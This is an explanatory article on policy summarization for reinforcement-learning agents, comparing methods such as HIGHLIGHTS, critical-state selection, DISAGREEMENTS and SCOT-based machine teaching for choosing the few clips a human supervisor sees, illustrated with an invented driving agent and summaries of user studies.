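# How to choose demonstrations that reduce uncertainty about the outcomes of an agent's actions

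## Why a person sees only a few examples, and what there is to choose

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. What they learn is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from reading the weights how an agent will drive in traffic, for example. So people watch the agent. They can't watch everything it does, so a person or an algorithm has to choose examples. Policy summarization is the study of how to choose them.

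Suppose a supervisor is riding in a car driven by such an agent. She can take the wheel whenever she wants, though doing so is inconvenient and takes effort. Before the trip, she has time to watch five short clips of the agent's past driving. If the clips make her trust the agent too much, she won't intervene when the car enters a situation it handles badly. If she trusts it too little, she will take the wheel so often that she gains little from having the agent drive. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies nearly the same situation, in which a human watches an agent work and can temporarily take over, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

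Their short paper compares two purposes the clips could serve. One is to let the supervisor work out what the agent would do in situations she has not seen. The other is to leave her less uncertain about what will follow from the agent's actions. Many clips serve both purposes, but the two can favour different clips, and a set of five leaves little room for compromise.

### States, actions and returns

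A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For a car, this is its speed, its lane and the positions of the vehicles around it. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state. The highway simulator in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) offers five: accelerate, decelerate, turn left, turn right, or stay idle. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and gives a *reward*, a number the designer uses to score what just happened. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states with the actions taken in them, so a video clip of the agent driving shows a trajectory. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

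The reward at a single step is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less. A reward one step later is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on.

Suppose γ is 0.9, each step of good progress earns 1, and a collision earns −10. A car holds its lane for two steps and hits something on the third. Its return is

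1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−10) = −6.2.

Another car brakes at the first step, earning 0, and then makes good progress for two steps. Its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. On the first step alone, holding the lane looked better because it earned 1. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) point out in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this delay makes it hard to explain an agent, since the action that mattered may have earned nothing at the time.

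Chance complicates the sum. If holding the lane ends in a collision only half the time, and otherwise earns a third 1, then the return is −6.2 or 2.71, and on average −1.745. That average is the kind of number agents work with. The *value* of a state is the expected return from there on if the agent follows a stated policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. With π for the policy, s for the state, a for the action and R for the rewards that arrive after time t:

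$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Many agents store an estimated Q-value for every available action and take the action with the highest estimate. They learn these estimates from experience, so the estimates can be badly wrong where an agent has had little experience.

### Describing a policy, or explaining one decision

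Most methods for explaining agents don't start from clips. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain: the agent's policy, a particular sequence of events, or a particular action. An explanation of a particular action might be an image of the game screen with the regions the network relied on highlighted.

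Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, posed the other task as a separate research problem. ("Strategy" is their word for policy.) They wanted a way to describe, before an agent acts, what it is likely to do, whereas most existing methods justified a decision after the agent had made it. Their longer article, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), *Summarizing agent strategies*, gives a medical example. An explanation of one decision lists the reasons a treatment agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a summary of the policy shows a range of patients in different conditions and the treatment the agent would give each.

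The summary is more useful to the supervisor in the car than an explanation of the current decision, mostly because of timing. The explanation would reach her while the car is moving. Menkes and colleagues doubt that a system could explain every state in real time and a person could still be expected to decide on the spot whether to step in. She needs some idea beforehand of where the agent is weak.

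A performance record, the obvious substitute for examples, does not show a person which situations an agent still cannot handle. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a passenger who hears that a car has driven over a million miles without causing an accident. The figure may persuade her to get in, but if she discovers a situation the car cannot handle during the drive, it may be too late to recover.

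A full list of what the agent would do in every state does not help either. A self-driving car's states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and other data from sensors such as cameras and radar. Amir and colleagues remark in the 2018 paper that even a very experienced driver has probably never considered many of these states, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front. People are also not good at simulating a system in their heads. The same paper cites research that found users' mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that people often confuse their models of different systems.

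*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), citing 2014 work by Dragan and Srinivasa, reports that people can learn to anticipate an agent's actions if they see enough examples, but that they never fully anticipate some behaviour. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) repeats a warning by Amitai and Amir that a few trajectories cannot easily summarise a general policy, which makes performance in new contexts hard to predict. Any summary is a small sample of the agent's behaviour, so it can at best be a better sample than others of the same length.

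### The selection problem

The formal version goes like this. Run the trained agent in its environment, or in a simulator, and record what it does. The recordings form a pool of trajectories, D. Fix a number K, the most that the viewer will sit through. A candidate summary S is any K trajectories from the pool. A criterion gives every candidate a score, and the method returns the candidate with the best one:

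$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subset D,\ |S| = K} \text{score}(S)$$

(When a lower score is better, max becomes min.) Amir and colleagues (2019) choose single state-action pairs. They also allow a version of the problem in which the length isn't fixed and the method looks for the shortest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses trajectories, because one second of a self-driving car's behavior reveals very little without what came before and after.

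K is small in practice. Amir and Amir showed people five clips of 40 consecutive states each, taken from 50 simulated games of a Pac-Man variant. Menkes and colleagues also used five examples, each a whole episode of simulated highway driving, partly because participants in a pilot study said seven felt too long.

Even when K is small, there are many possible summaries. A pool of 100 trajectories gives 75,287,520 different summaries of five, and a pool of 1,000 gives more than eight trillion. A summary's score generally depends on the whole set of clips, so ranking clips individually and keeping the top five would avoid the large search but could miss the best summary. For example, two clips of the same near miss may each be excellent alone, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. Menkes and colleagues therefore rule out checking every subset and use a search method that samples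 and recombines promising ones.

The pool of recorded trajectories also matters, because no criterion can select a situation that the agent never encountered during recording. If a dangerous situation occurs in one in fifty trajectories, a pool of 100 independent trajectories has about a 13% chance of containing no example of it.

### Why the criterion matters

Amir and Amir give two reasons to choose examples rather than have the supervisor watch some ordinary driving. Much of what an agent encounters is of no interest to anyone, such as an hour stuck in traffic for a self-driving car, and people who face a long recording may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss important parts. Their experiments include two baselines that represent ordinary watching. "First" shows the opening trajectories of the agent's run, as if the supervisor had watched until time ran out. "Random" samples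 trajectories uniformly from the whole record, so common situations dominate.

Huang and colleagues observe that in many tasks, the agent's choice of action has little effect on the outcome in most states. On an empty highway, a car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without changing much. But if the vehicle directly ahead brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. Someone who watches the agent drive on an empty highway for ten minutes learns its habits there well, but doesn't learn how it responds when the vehicle ahead brakes.

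Showing viewers only the dramatic moments can also mislead them. Sequeira and Gervasio built video game agents with different strengths and weaknesses and showed people several kinds of summary of the agents' play. Summaries with only good moments, or only bad ones, could give viewers false expectations of how well an agent performs. Leaving out the dull parts also affects what viewers believe about the agent, and they cannot correct for clips they never saw.

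A method therefore needs a rule for what counts as a good summary, and the proposed rules differ. One selects states with a large gap between the best and worst available actions. Another selects the summary from which the agent's policy can best be reconstructed, on the theory that a viewer who can predict the agent understands it. Menkes and colleagues give a counterexample to the second rule, at least for a supervisor deciding when to take over. In their example, a car on an open road occasionally changes lanes for no reason. Because this behaviour is suboptimal and open road is common in the data, a summary chosen to help viewers predict the agent may include clips of it. But the lane changes affect neither travel time nor safety, so the clips would help the supervisor predict the car without helping her decide when to take the wheel. Menkes and colleagues suggest that clips from situations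 where the outcomes of different actions are highly uncertain might serve her better.

That argument rests on a single imagined road. It shows that the choice of rule can change what the viewer sees, but not which rule is best in general.

### An invented driving agent

A small invented example illustrates the disagreement. A driving agent can keep its lane, change lanes or brake, and it meets only four situations. The table gives each situation's share of cases, the agent's own Q-value for each action, and the action the agent takes, which is always the one with the highest Q-value.

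| Situation | Share of cases | Q: keep lane | Q: change lane | Q: brake | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 70% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 | Keep lane |
| Slow car ahead | 20% | 4 | 9 | 7 | Change lane |
| Car cutting in | 8% | −10 | 2 | 6 | Brake |
| Blocked left lane | 2% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | Keep lane |

When the left lane is blocked, the agent's estimates are wrong, but neither the agent nor the table has this information. Keeping lane there actually returns −8, and braking returns 5. The agent estimates nearly equal returns for the three actions and chooses to keep lane, which is 13 points worse than braking. Its estimates are accurate in the other three situations.

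The viewer can see two of the four situations, each with the agent's action in it, so there are six possible pairs. If each clip is instead drawn at random from the agent's cases, both clips show open road 49% of the time, and the blocked lane appears in fewer than 4% of such summaries. Five random clips would include it less than 10% of the time, and she would have to watch 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

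She will ride with this agent, and she can take the wheel. Which two situations should she see?

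## Choosing the states where the choice of action matters most

One answer is to show her the situations where the most depends on what the agent does. To find such situations automatically, a program needs a number for how much depends on the action in each state, and the agent's own Q-values supply one. The *importance* of a state is the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value among the available actions:

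$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For the invented driving agent, the open road has an importance of 10.0 − 9.7 = 0.3. The slow car ahead scores 9 − 4 = 5, the car cutting in scores 6 − (−10) = 16, and the blocked left lane scores 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2. A summary of two situations therefore shows the car cutting in and the slow car ahead. The supervisor sees the agent brake and overtake, and both choices are right. She doesn't see the blocked lane, where the agent makes its one serious mistake. Even a summary of three would leave it out, because it ranks last. The agent estimates that all three actions there lead to about the same return.

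HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir built on this measure, is a standard baseline for later work. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, call it the most common algorithm for summarising an agent's strategy. The field is small, though, and Saulières lists only 29 works on policy summaries, compared with 88 that replace or build the policy in a readable form such as a decision tree. Thirteen of the 29 show sequences of states and actions, and eight show single critical states. Some of these 21 don't rank states by importance but choose examples from which a viewer could reconstruct the policy.

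### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the trained agent in a simulator and assembles the summary along the way. It keeps a list of at most k clips, each with the importance of the state that earned it a place, and a buffer with the last l states and actions. In the published experiments k was 5 and l was 40. Each step of the simulation goes like this:

1. The agent acts, and the state and action go into the buffer. If the buffer is full, the oldest entry drops out.
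2. The program computes the importance of the state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the list has room, the state gets a place. If the list is full, the state gets a place only if its importance exceeds the lowest importance in the list, and the clip with that lowest importance drops out.
4. Ten steps after a state gets a place, the program saves the buffer as its clip. The viewer will see 29 states that lead up to the important one, the important state itself, and ten that follow.
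5. For 50 steps after a state gets a place, no other state can get one, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

This takes much less computation than searching over whole summaries, because the program scores each state once and stores only k clips. Amir and Amir point out that it could run during the agent's training without extra computation.

However, the gap between clips can make the program miss a more important state. Suppose a near miss starts in a state of importance 6, which the program adds to the list, and reaches a state of importance 16 twenty steps later. The program skips the second state because it falls within the 50-step gap, and the saved clip ends ten steps before that state.

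Scoring each state separately can also fill the summary with near-duplicates if the most important situations in a task resemble each other. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in step 3. A new state can replace only the most similar state in the list, and only if the new state is more important. Suppose a list of two holds a near miss with importance 16 and an overtaking manoeuvre with importance 5, and the agent then has a second, very similar near miss with importance 15. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the overtaking manoeuvre with the second near miss, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 15 with 16 and leaves the list unchanged.

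The variant needs a measure of distance between states, such as Euclidean distance when a state is a list of numbers. It can also keep an unimportant clip that entered the list early until a more important state appears that is more similar to that clip than to any other on the list.

### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested whether these summaries help people tell good agents from bad ones. They trained three agents to play a Pac-Man variant for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, made by the same method and with the score hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. Every participant compared all three pairs of agents under every method.

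The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with the two forms of ordinary watching, opening clips and random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. An increase of 12.09 times in the odds would raise accuracy from 50% to 92%, and an increase of 2.38 times would raise it from 50% to 70%.

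The larger ratio is partly due to how bad the opening clips were. They misled people about the easiest pair, the 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game and participants expected it to die soon. HIGHLIGHTS significantly outperformed random clips for only one pair, the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too alike for people to tell apart from any summary, and that random clips were enough to judge the easiest pair.

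The second experiment, with 48 new participants, gave stronger results. People did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (odds ratio 3.06) and better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5.15), and this time the advantage held for all three pairs. For the hardest pair, the 200-episode and 400-episode agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other two pairs.

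For the hardest pair, participants often explained their choice by citing a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent. So diversity probably helped by adding a failure to the summary, but much of the measured gain may come from that one clip.

People's confidence did not track their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants judged the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their answers. In the second, they were again more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir's explanation is that people who watch a short summary don't know what it leaves out and may think they have seen enough. For the same reason, how sure the supervisor in the car feels after five clips is a poor guide to how well she understands the agent.

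Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a smaller benefit in a later test, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked people to judge agents' priorities, for example whether a driving agent put speed above staying in the right-hand lane. The analysis included 127 people for simulated highway driving and 159 for Pac-Man, each group split over four conditions. HIGHLIGHTS beat randomly sampled clips in Pac-Man but not on the highway. Septon and colleagues suspect that highway driving leaves too little room for agents to behave differently.

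However, the Pac-Man summaries used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and a modified importance formula, while the highway summaries used the original algorithm, so the failure on the highway could also come from the difference in method. Either way, good results in Pac-Man don't guarantee good results in driving.

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues start from the same intuition. In what they call a *critical state*, a few actions lead to good outcomes and most lead to mediocre or bad ones. They give two ways to find such states. One compares the best action with the average over all actions, and counts a state as critical if the difference exceeds a threshold t:

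$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) > t$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, and the average is the agent's expected return if it picks its next action at random.

The other way uses the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action in a state, and highest when it picks every action equally often. A state is critical if the policy's entropy in that state is below a threshold.

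The entropy rule only works for an agent that acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. The invented driving agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its entropy is zero in all four situations and all four would count as critical. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by training their agents with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for acting randomly to the normal reward. Such an agent learns to behave randomly on an empty road and purposefully when a wrong move would have serious consequences. Even so, they found the Q-value rule more reliable in practice, because an agent can learn to exploit features of the simulator to raise its entropy.

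To avoid repetition, they record 10,000 steps of driving, take the most critical 10%, sort these into ten clusters of similar states, and show the most critical state from each cluster.

Huang and colleagues also set out how a supervisor should use what she has seen. She can leave the agent alone if she doesn't consider a situation critical, or if she does but saw the agent act well in similar critical states beforehand. If a situation looks critical to her and the agent doesn't treat it as critical, she should take control immediately.

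Under this scheme, the absence of the blocked lane from the summary would be a warning. But the supervisor would have to recognise that a blocked lane is dangerous and work out from ten examples which other states the agent treats as critical. Huang and colleagues call this burden on the user the main drawback of their approach.

Their first study suggests that people are not good at noticing such omissions. They showed 72 participants hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong, each with at most one flaw, or just told them how often the policy won. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent taking a wrong action, but did not fall significantly when a set was missing a critical state. Participants who saw sets with a missing or superfluous critical state tended to take control more often, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

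The main study used two driving agents, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the less trained agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty participants saw both agents in one of three ways: ten critical states, a one-minute drive, or randomly selected states. They then rated their trust in each agent and said how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

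People who had seen critical states tended to trust the better agent more, but the difference was not significant. Across the seven situations that were actually critical, they were more willing to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no significant difference. This is encouraging for a supervisor who must decide when to take control. But the participants were answering questions about pictures of traffic, and intervening had no consequences for them. Those who saw critical states were also less willing overall to take control from either agent, including the one that failed in some of the seven situations.

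### When the worst action is irrelevant

Amir and Amir acknowledge several weaknesses in their importance measure. One is that it depends on the worst available action, which a competent agent may never consider. Suppose the driving agent had a fourth action, swerving into the barrier, with a Q-value of −20 in every situation. The importance of the open road would rise from 0.3 to 30, the slow car would score 29, and the car cutting in and the blocked lane would both score 26. The open road would then rank first only because swerving would lose the agent the most there.

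Amir and Amir suggest measures based on the variance of the Q-values or on regret as possible replacements. Later studies often use the gap between the best and second-best actions, a change that Amitai and Amir credit to Huber and colleagues. Septon and colleagues needed this change because their Pac-Man agents often ignored redundant actions and gave them low Q-values. Four of the nine possible actions, for example, were diagonal moves that the game converts into ordinary ones. But this gap can miss states where a wrong choice is disastrous. If braking and changing lanes would avoid a crash equally well but staying in the lane would cause one, the score is zero.

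For the invented agent with its original three actions, all three formulas put the same two situations on top:

| Situation | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Slow car ahead | 5 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Car cutting in | 16 | 6.67 | 4 |
| Blocked left lane | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The blocked lane ranks last or ties for last in every column. No formula that rewards a wide spread in these Q-values can bring it to the top, because the Q-values are wrong. With the correct returns, −8 for keeping lane and 5 for braking, its importance would be at least 13, and it would be one of the two situations the supervisor sees.

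### When the agent misjudges the stakes

Amir and Amir also recognise this problem, warning that a low-quality agent may not identify the states that people would consider important. Their own data may show this. Participants rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the best-trained agent. The paper suggests that this could be because the other two agents had less accurate Q-values, or because weak agents have fewer skills to show. The method is least reliable for the agents that a supervisor most needs to be warned about.

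As a remedy, they propose not relying on the agent's judgment alone, for example by combining the importance scores of several agents. Suppose a second driving agent has learned the correct returns at the blocked lane, where the return for changing lanes is between those for the other two actions, and agrees with the first agent everywhere else. Its importance score for the blocked lane is 13. The average over the two agents is 6.6, which is high enough for the blocked lane to replace the slow car in a summary of two states. Averaging changes nothing if both agents learned from similar experience and have the same blind spot.

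Amitai and Amir use a second agent more directly. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, is for people who must choose between two agents, and it looks for states in which the two would act differently. One agent controls the run, and at every state the program checks which action each agent would take. When the actions differ, the program lets the second agent act for a few steps, records what happens, and then returns to the state where they disagreed. The agents then swap roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up.

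A disagreement may be trivial, since two agents might overtake the same car on different sides, each rating the other's choice as poor, and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks disagreements by importance, which is the difference in value between the last states the two agents reach. To calculate a state's value, it puts both agents' Q-values on a common scale and adds the two agents' estimates for that state. At the blocked lane, an agent that brakes and an agent that keeps lane would soon be in very different positions, and the second agent's estimates would reflect that even if the first agent's didn't.

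In one study, 74 participants chose between agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, they picked the better agent significantly more often after seeing disagreement summaries than after seeing separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

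A second study asked 45 people about the driving style of highway agents and found a clear advantage in only one comparison. Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary, in which one agent stayed in the bottom lane throughout. Disagreement summaries also show both agents at once, so some of their benefit may come from the side-by-side view rather than the choice of states.

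### High stakes and uncertainty

Importance measures how much the agent expects its choice of action to affect the return. It uses only the expected return of each action, so it doesn't reflect how reliable that estimate is or how widely the actual returns may vary around it. It also doesn't reflect what the viewer already believes. In the example, the car cutting in has by far the highest importance, and the agent's estimates there are accurate. But if the supervisor already expects the agent to brake, the clip will tell her little.

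Importance also doesn't depend on how common a situation is. The two situations with the highest importance make up only 28% of the invented agent's cases. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice by citing one specific event. They recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that people don't give such events too much or too little weight.

Summaries can also select states by criteria other than importance. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes summaries that select states the agent visits very often or very rarely, states that are more favourable than their surroundings, and states in which the agent is confident or indecisive. According to the paper, states in which the agent is indecisive could reveal its limitations.

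If nearly equal Q-values count as indecision, this rule would show the supervisor the blocked lane and the open road, the two situations that selecting by importance leaves out. She would see the agent's mistake at the blocked lane, where it wrongly rates the actions as about equally good. But the rule can't distinguish that mistake from the harmless case of the open road, where the three actions really are about equally good.

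## Choosing demonstrations from which the policy can be reconstructed

Importance and indecision are properties of the agent and don't depend on what a viewer would conclude from a clip. *Machine teaching* starts with the conclusion the viewer should reach and works backwards to the examples. An ordinary machine learning algorithm works out a model from examples, whereas in machine teaching the teacher already has the right model, knows how the learner learns, and picks a small set of examples that will lead the learner to that model.

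For a policy summary, the right model is the agent's policy and the learner is the person watching. Nobody knows exactly how people learn from clips, so researchers put a *user model* in the person's place. This is an algorithm that generalises from the summary to states the summary doesn't contain. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* gives the objective as

$$\max_{T \subset D,\ |T| = k} \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\ \pi^*\big)$$

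Here D is the pool of recorded state-action pairs, T is a summary of k of them, and π* is the agent's policy. The user model M infers a policy π̂(T, M) from the summary, and ρ measures how similar π̂ is to π*, for example by the share of unseen states in which both choose the same action. A rule that selects the summary from which M best recovers the policy is a *reconstruction criterion*.

The score depends on M as much as on the summary, so a bad guess about how people learn can produce a bad summary.

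### How much the assumed learner matters

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. They built 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other vehicle. The car's reward was a weighted sum of features such as closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration and turning. They assumed that a viewer knows the features but has to infer the weights. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one drive the same way, so a clip of either doesn't help the viewer infer the weights. A clip of the car speeding up to merge in front of someone rules out the more cautious weights.

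The simplest user model makes exact inferences, discarding every set of weights for which the observed path is not optimal. A single clip was enough for this learner to identify the weights, because every other set would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation. People can't see such small differences, let alone work out which weights they rule out.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried five approximate models. Some eliminate a set of weights if the path it would produce matches the observed path poorly, while others only treat those weights as less likely. Each model measures the match by the reward the two paths earn, the physical distance between them, or whether they follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front or behind.

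Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and kept 161 after an attention check. Each person watched the clips chosen for one user model and then, in six new situations, chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style. The score was the person's stated confidence, counted as negative for a wrong answer. The best set of clips came from the model that eliminates weights whose path would be visibly far from the one on screen, and it beat the clip chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of the five models and then tested it.

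Even the winning clips did not significantly beat eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23), seemingly because of how people generalise. People who had seen the car merge behind another vehicle, but never in front, did worse on tests of merging in front than people who had seen neither. They apparently concluded that the car always merges behind. When the researchers added clips so that every strategy appeared at least once, the method did beat random situations (p = 0.049), whereas random clips with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). The method's result was barely significant, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The number of clips had almost no relation to how well people did (r = 0.03).

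This gives the supervisor with her five clips a reason to worry about one-sided examples, since seeing a clip of polite driving can make her prediction worse than seeing no clip.

### Inferring a reward and planning from it

The user models in this experiment are all forms of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. A viewer who does this can predict what the agent will do in a new state by working out which action would earn the most reward.

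The mathematics is simple if the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w holds their weights. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The Q-value is then w·μ(s, a). If an optimal agent chooses a, no other action b can have a higher Q-value, so

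$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } b$$

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights consistent with a set of demonstrations lie where all its half-spaces overlap.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that can cross mud or go around it. Let m be the penalty for crossing a patch of mud and c the penalty for a step, and ignore discounting. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, m must be at least 2c. If it then crosses another patch when it could have taken four extra steps to avoid it, m can be at most 4c. In the paper's example, m is 3 and c is 1, which fits both limits.

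The viewer still doesn't know m exactly, but she may not need to. If the robot only ever chooses between one patch of mud and a detour of two, four, six or more steps, every value of m between 2c and 4c leads to the same behaviour. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that narrows the weights down to the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, meaning all the rewards under which the policy is optimal. Demonstrations can't identify the true reward itself, because infinitely many rewards explain any policy.

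Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, works like this:

1. Compute μ for every state and action under the agent's policy.
2. List the half-spaces that the whole policy implies.
3. Remove the redundant ones by linear programming. For example, m ≤ 6c adds nothing once m ≤ 4c is on the list.
4. Run the policy from each starting state and note which of the remaining half-spaces each trajectory establishes.
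5. Pick the trajectory that establishes the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

This turns the search for demonstrations into the set cover problem, which means covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. The greedy choice in step 5 may not give the smallest summary. Brown and Niekum state an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the demonstrations contain no errors. In problems of this kind, that figure usually means that if the best method needs k picks to cover every item, a greedy method covers at least 63% of the items with k picks.

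Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an older method by Cakmak and Lopes that measures uncertainty directly, by estimating the volume of the region of possible weights, and adds demonstrations that shrink it. On 20 random grids of 81 cells, SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learner that saw them took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The volume method, in its most careful setting, stopped at between eight and nine pairs, and the learner then took a wrong action in 18.6% of states. It also took almost three hours per grid, compared with one second for SCOT.

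The volume method stopped early because volume can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose the demonstrations show two equally good actions in the same state. The constraints then force the two Q-values to be equal, which flattens the region of possible weights into a sheet. A sheet has no volume, so the measured uncertainty is zero, although many different rewards are still possible.

SCOT also assumes that the agent acts optimally, and this limitation matters more for the supervisor. A viewer who infers rewards under this assumption will read a mistake as a preference. If she sees the hypothetical driving agent keep its lane when the left lane is blocked, she may conclude that it doesn't mind what happens next, when in fact it has misjudged what will happen.

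Brown and Niekum also built a learner that uses the fact that a teacher chose its demonstrations. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations are both optimal and a good choice for teaching. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently from SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. A person could reason the same way about what a summary leaves out, but only if she knows how the method chose the clips.

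### Copying the action seen in similar states

Instead of inferring a reward, a viewer might simply look for the clip that most resembles the new situation and expect the agent to do the same thing again. This is *imitation learning*, a direct mapping from states to actions without reference to a goal. *Exploring Computational User Models* introduces a way to choose summaries for such a viewer. The paper supports the idea that people may predict this way with evidence from psychology that they classify new objects by comparing them with remembered ones.

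The user model is a *Gaussian random field*. It treats every state as a point in a network and connects each pair of states with a strength v that depends on how similar they are. Take one action, braking, and let p(s) be the model's prediction, between 0 and 1, that the agent brakes in state s. In states from the summary, p is fixed at 1 if the agent braked and 0 if it didn't. In every other state, p is the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

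$$p(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')\, p(s')}{\sum_{s'} v(s,s')}$$

Suppose an unseen state is connected to only two clips, with strength 0.8 to one in which the agent brakes and 0.2 to one in which it keeps its lane. Then p is 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the model predicts braking. Unseen states also influence one another, so the program solves the equations for all of them together. With more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each action against the rest.

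The selection method builds the summary one pair at a time. It tries adding each remaining state-action pair, recomputes the predictions, and counts how many of the other unseen states the model still gets wrong:

$$\langle s,a\rangle^* = \arg\min_{\langle s,a\rangle \in U}\ \sum_{\langle s',a'\rangle \in U \setminus \langle s,a\rangle} \mathbb{1}\big[a' \neq \hat{\pi}^{+}(s')\big]$$

U is the set of pairs outside the summary, and π̂⁺ is the policy the model infers after a candidate pair is added. The pair that leaves the fewest errors goes into the summary. A state that resembles many others is therefore a good choice if the model is wrong about them, because one example can correct the whole group, while an example of an unusual state corrects little beyond that state.

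### Matching the summary to the learner

The same paper tests what happens when a summary made for one kind of learner is given to the other. The simulations use three tasks. In the gridworld, an agent moves across a grid of 81 tiles whose colours determine rewards from −100 to 100. In a small Pac-Man game, the agent heads for the nearest food it can reach without meeting a ghost. In a simulator of HIV treatment, it reads six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs. SCOT chose the summaries for the reward-inferring learner. If it finished early, random trajectories filled the rest of the summary.

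The imitator predicted actions more accurately in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, while the reward-inferring learner was more accurate in the gridworld. The gridworld result makes sense because the agent there may be heading for a valuable tile several steps away, and the imitator's input included only the colours of the current tile and its neighbours.

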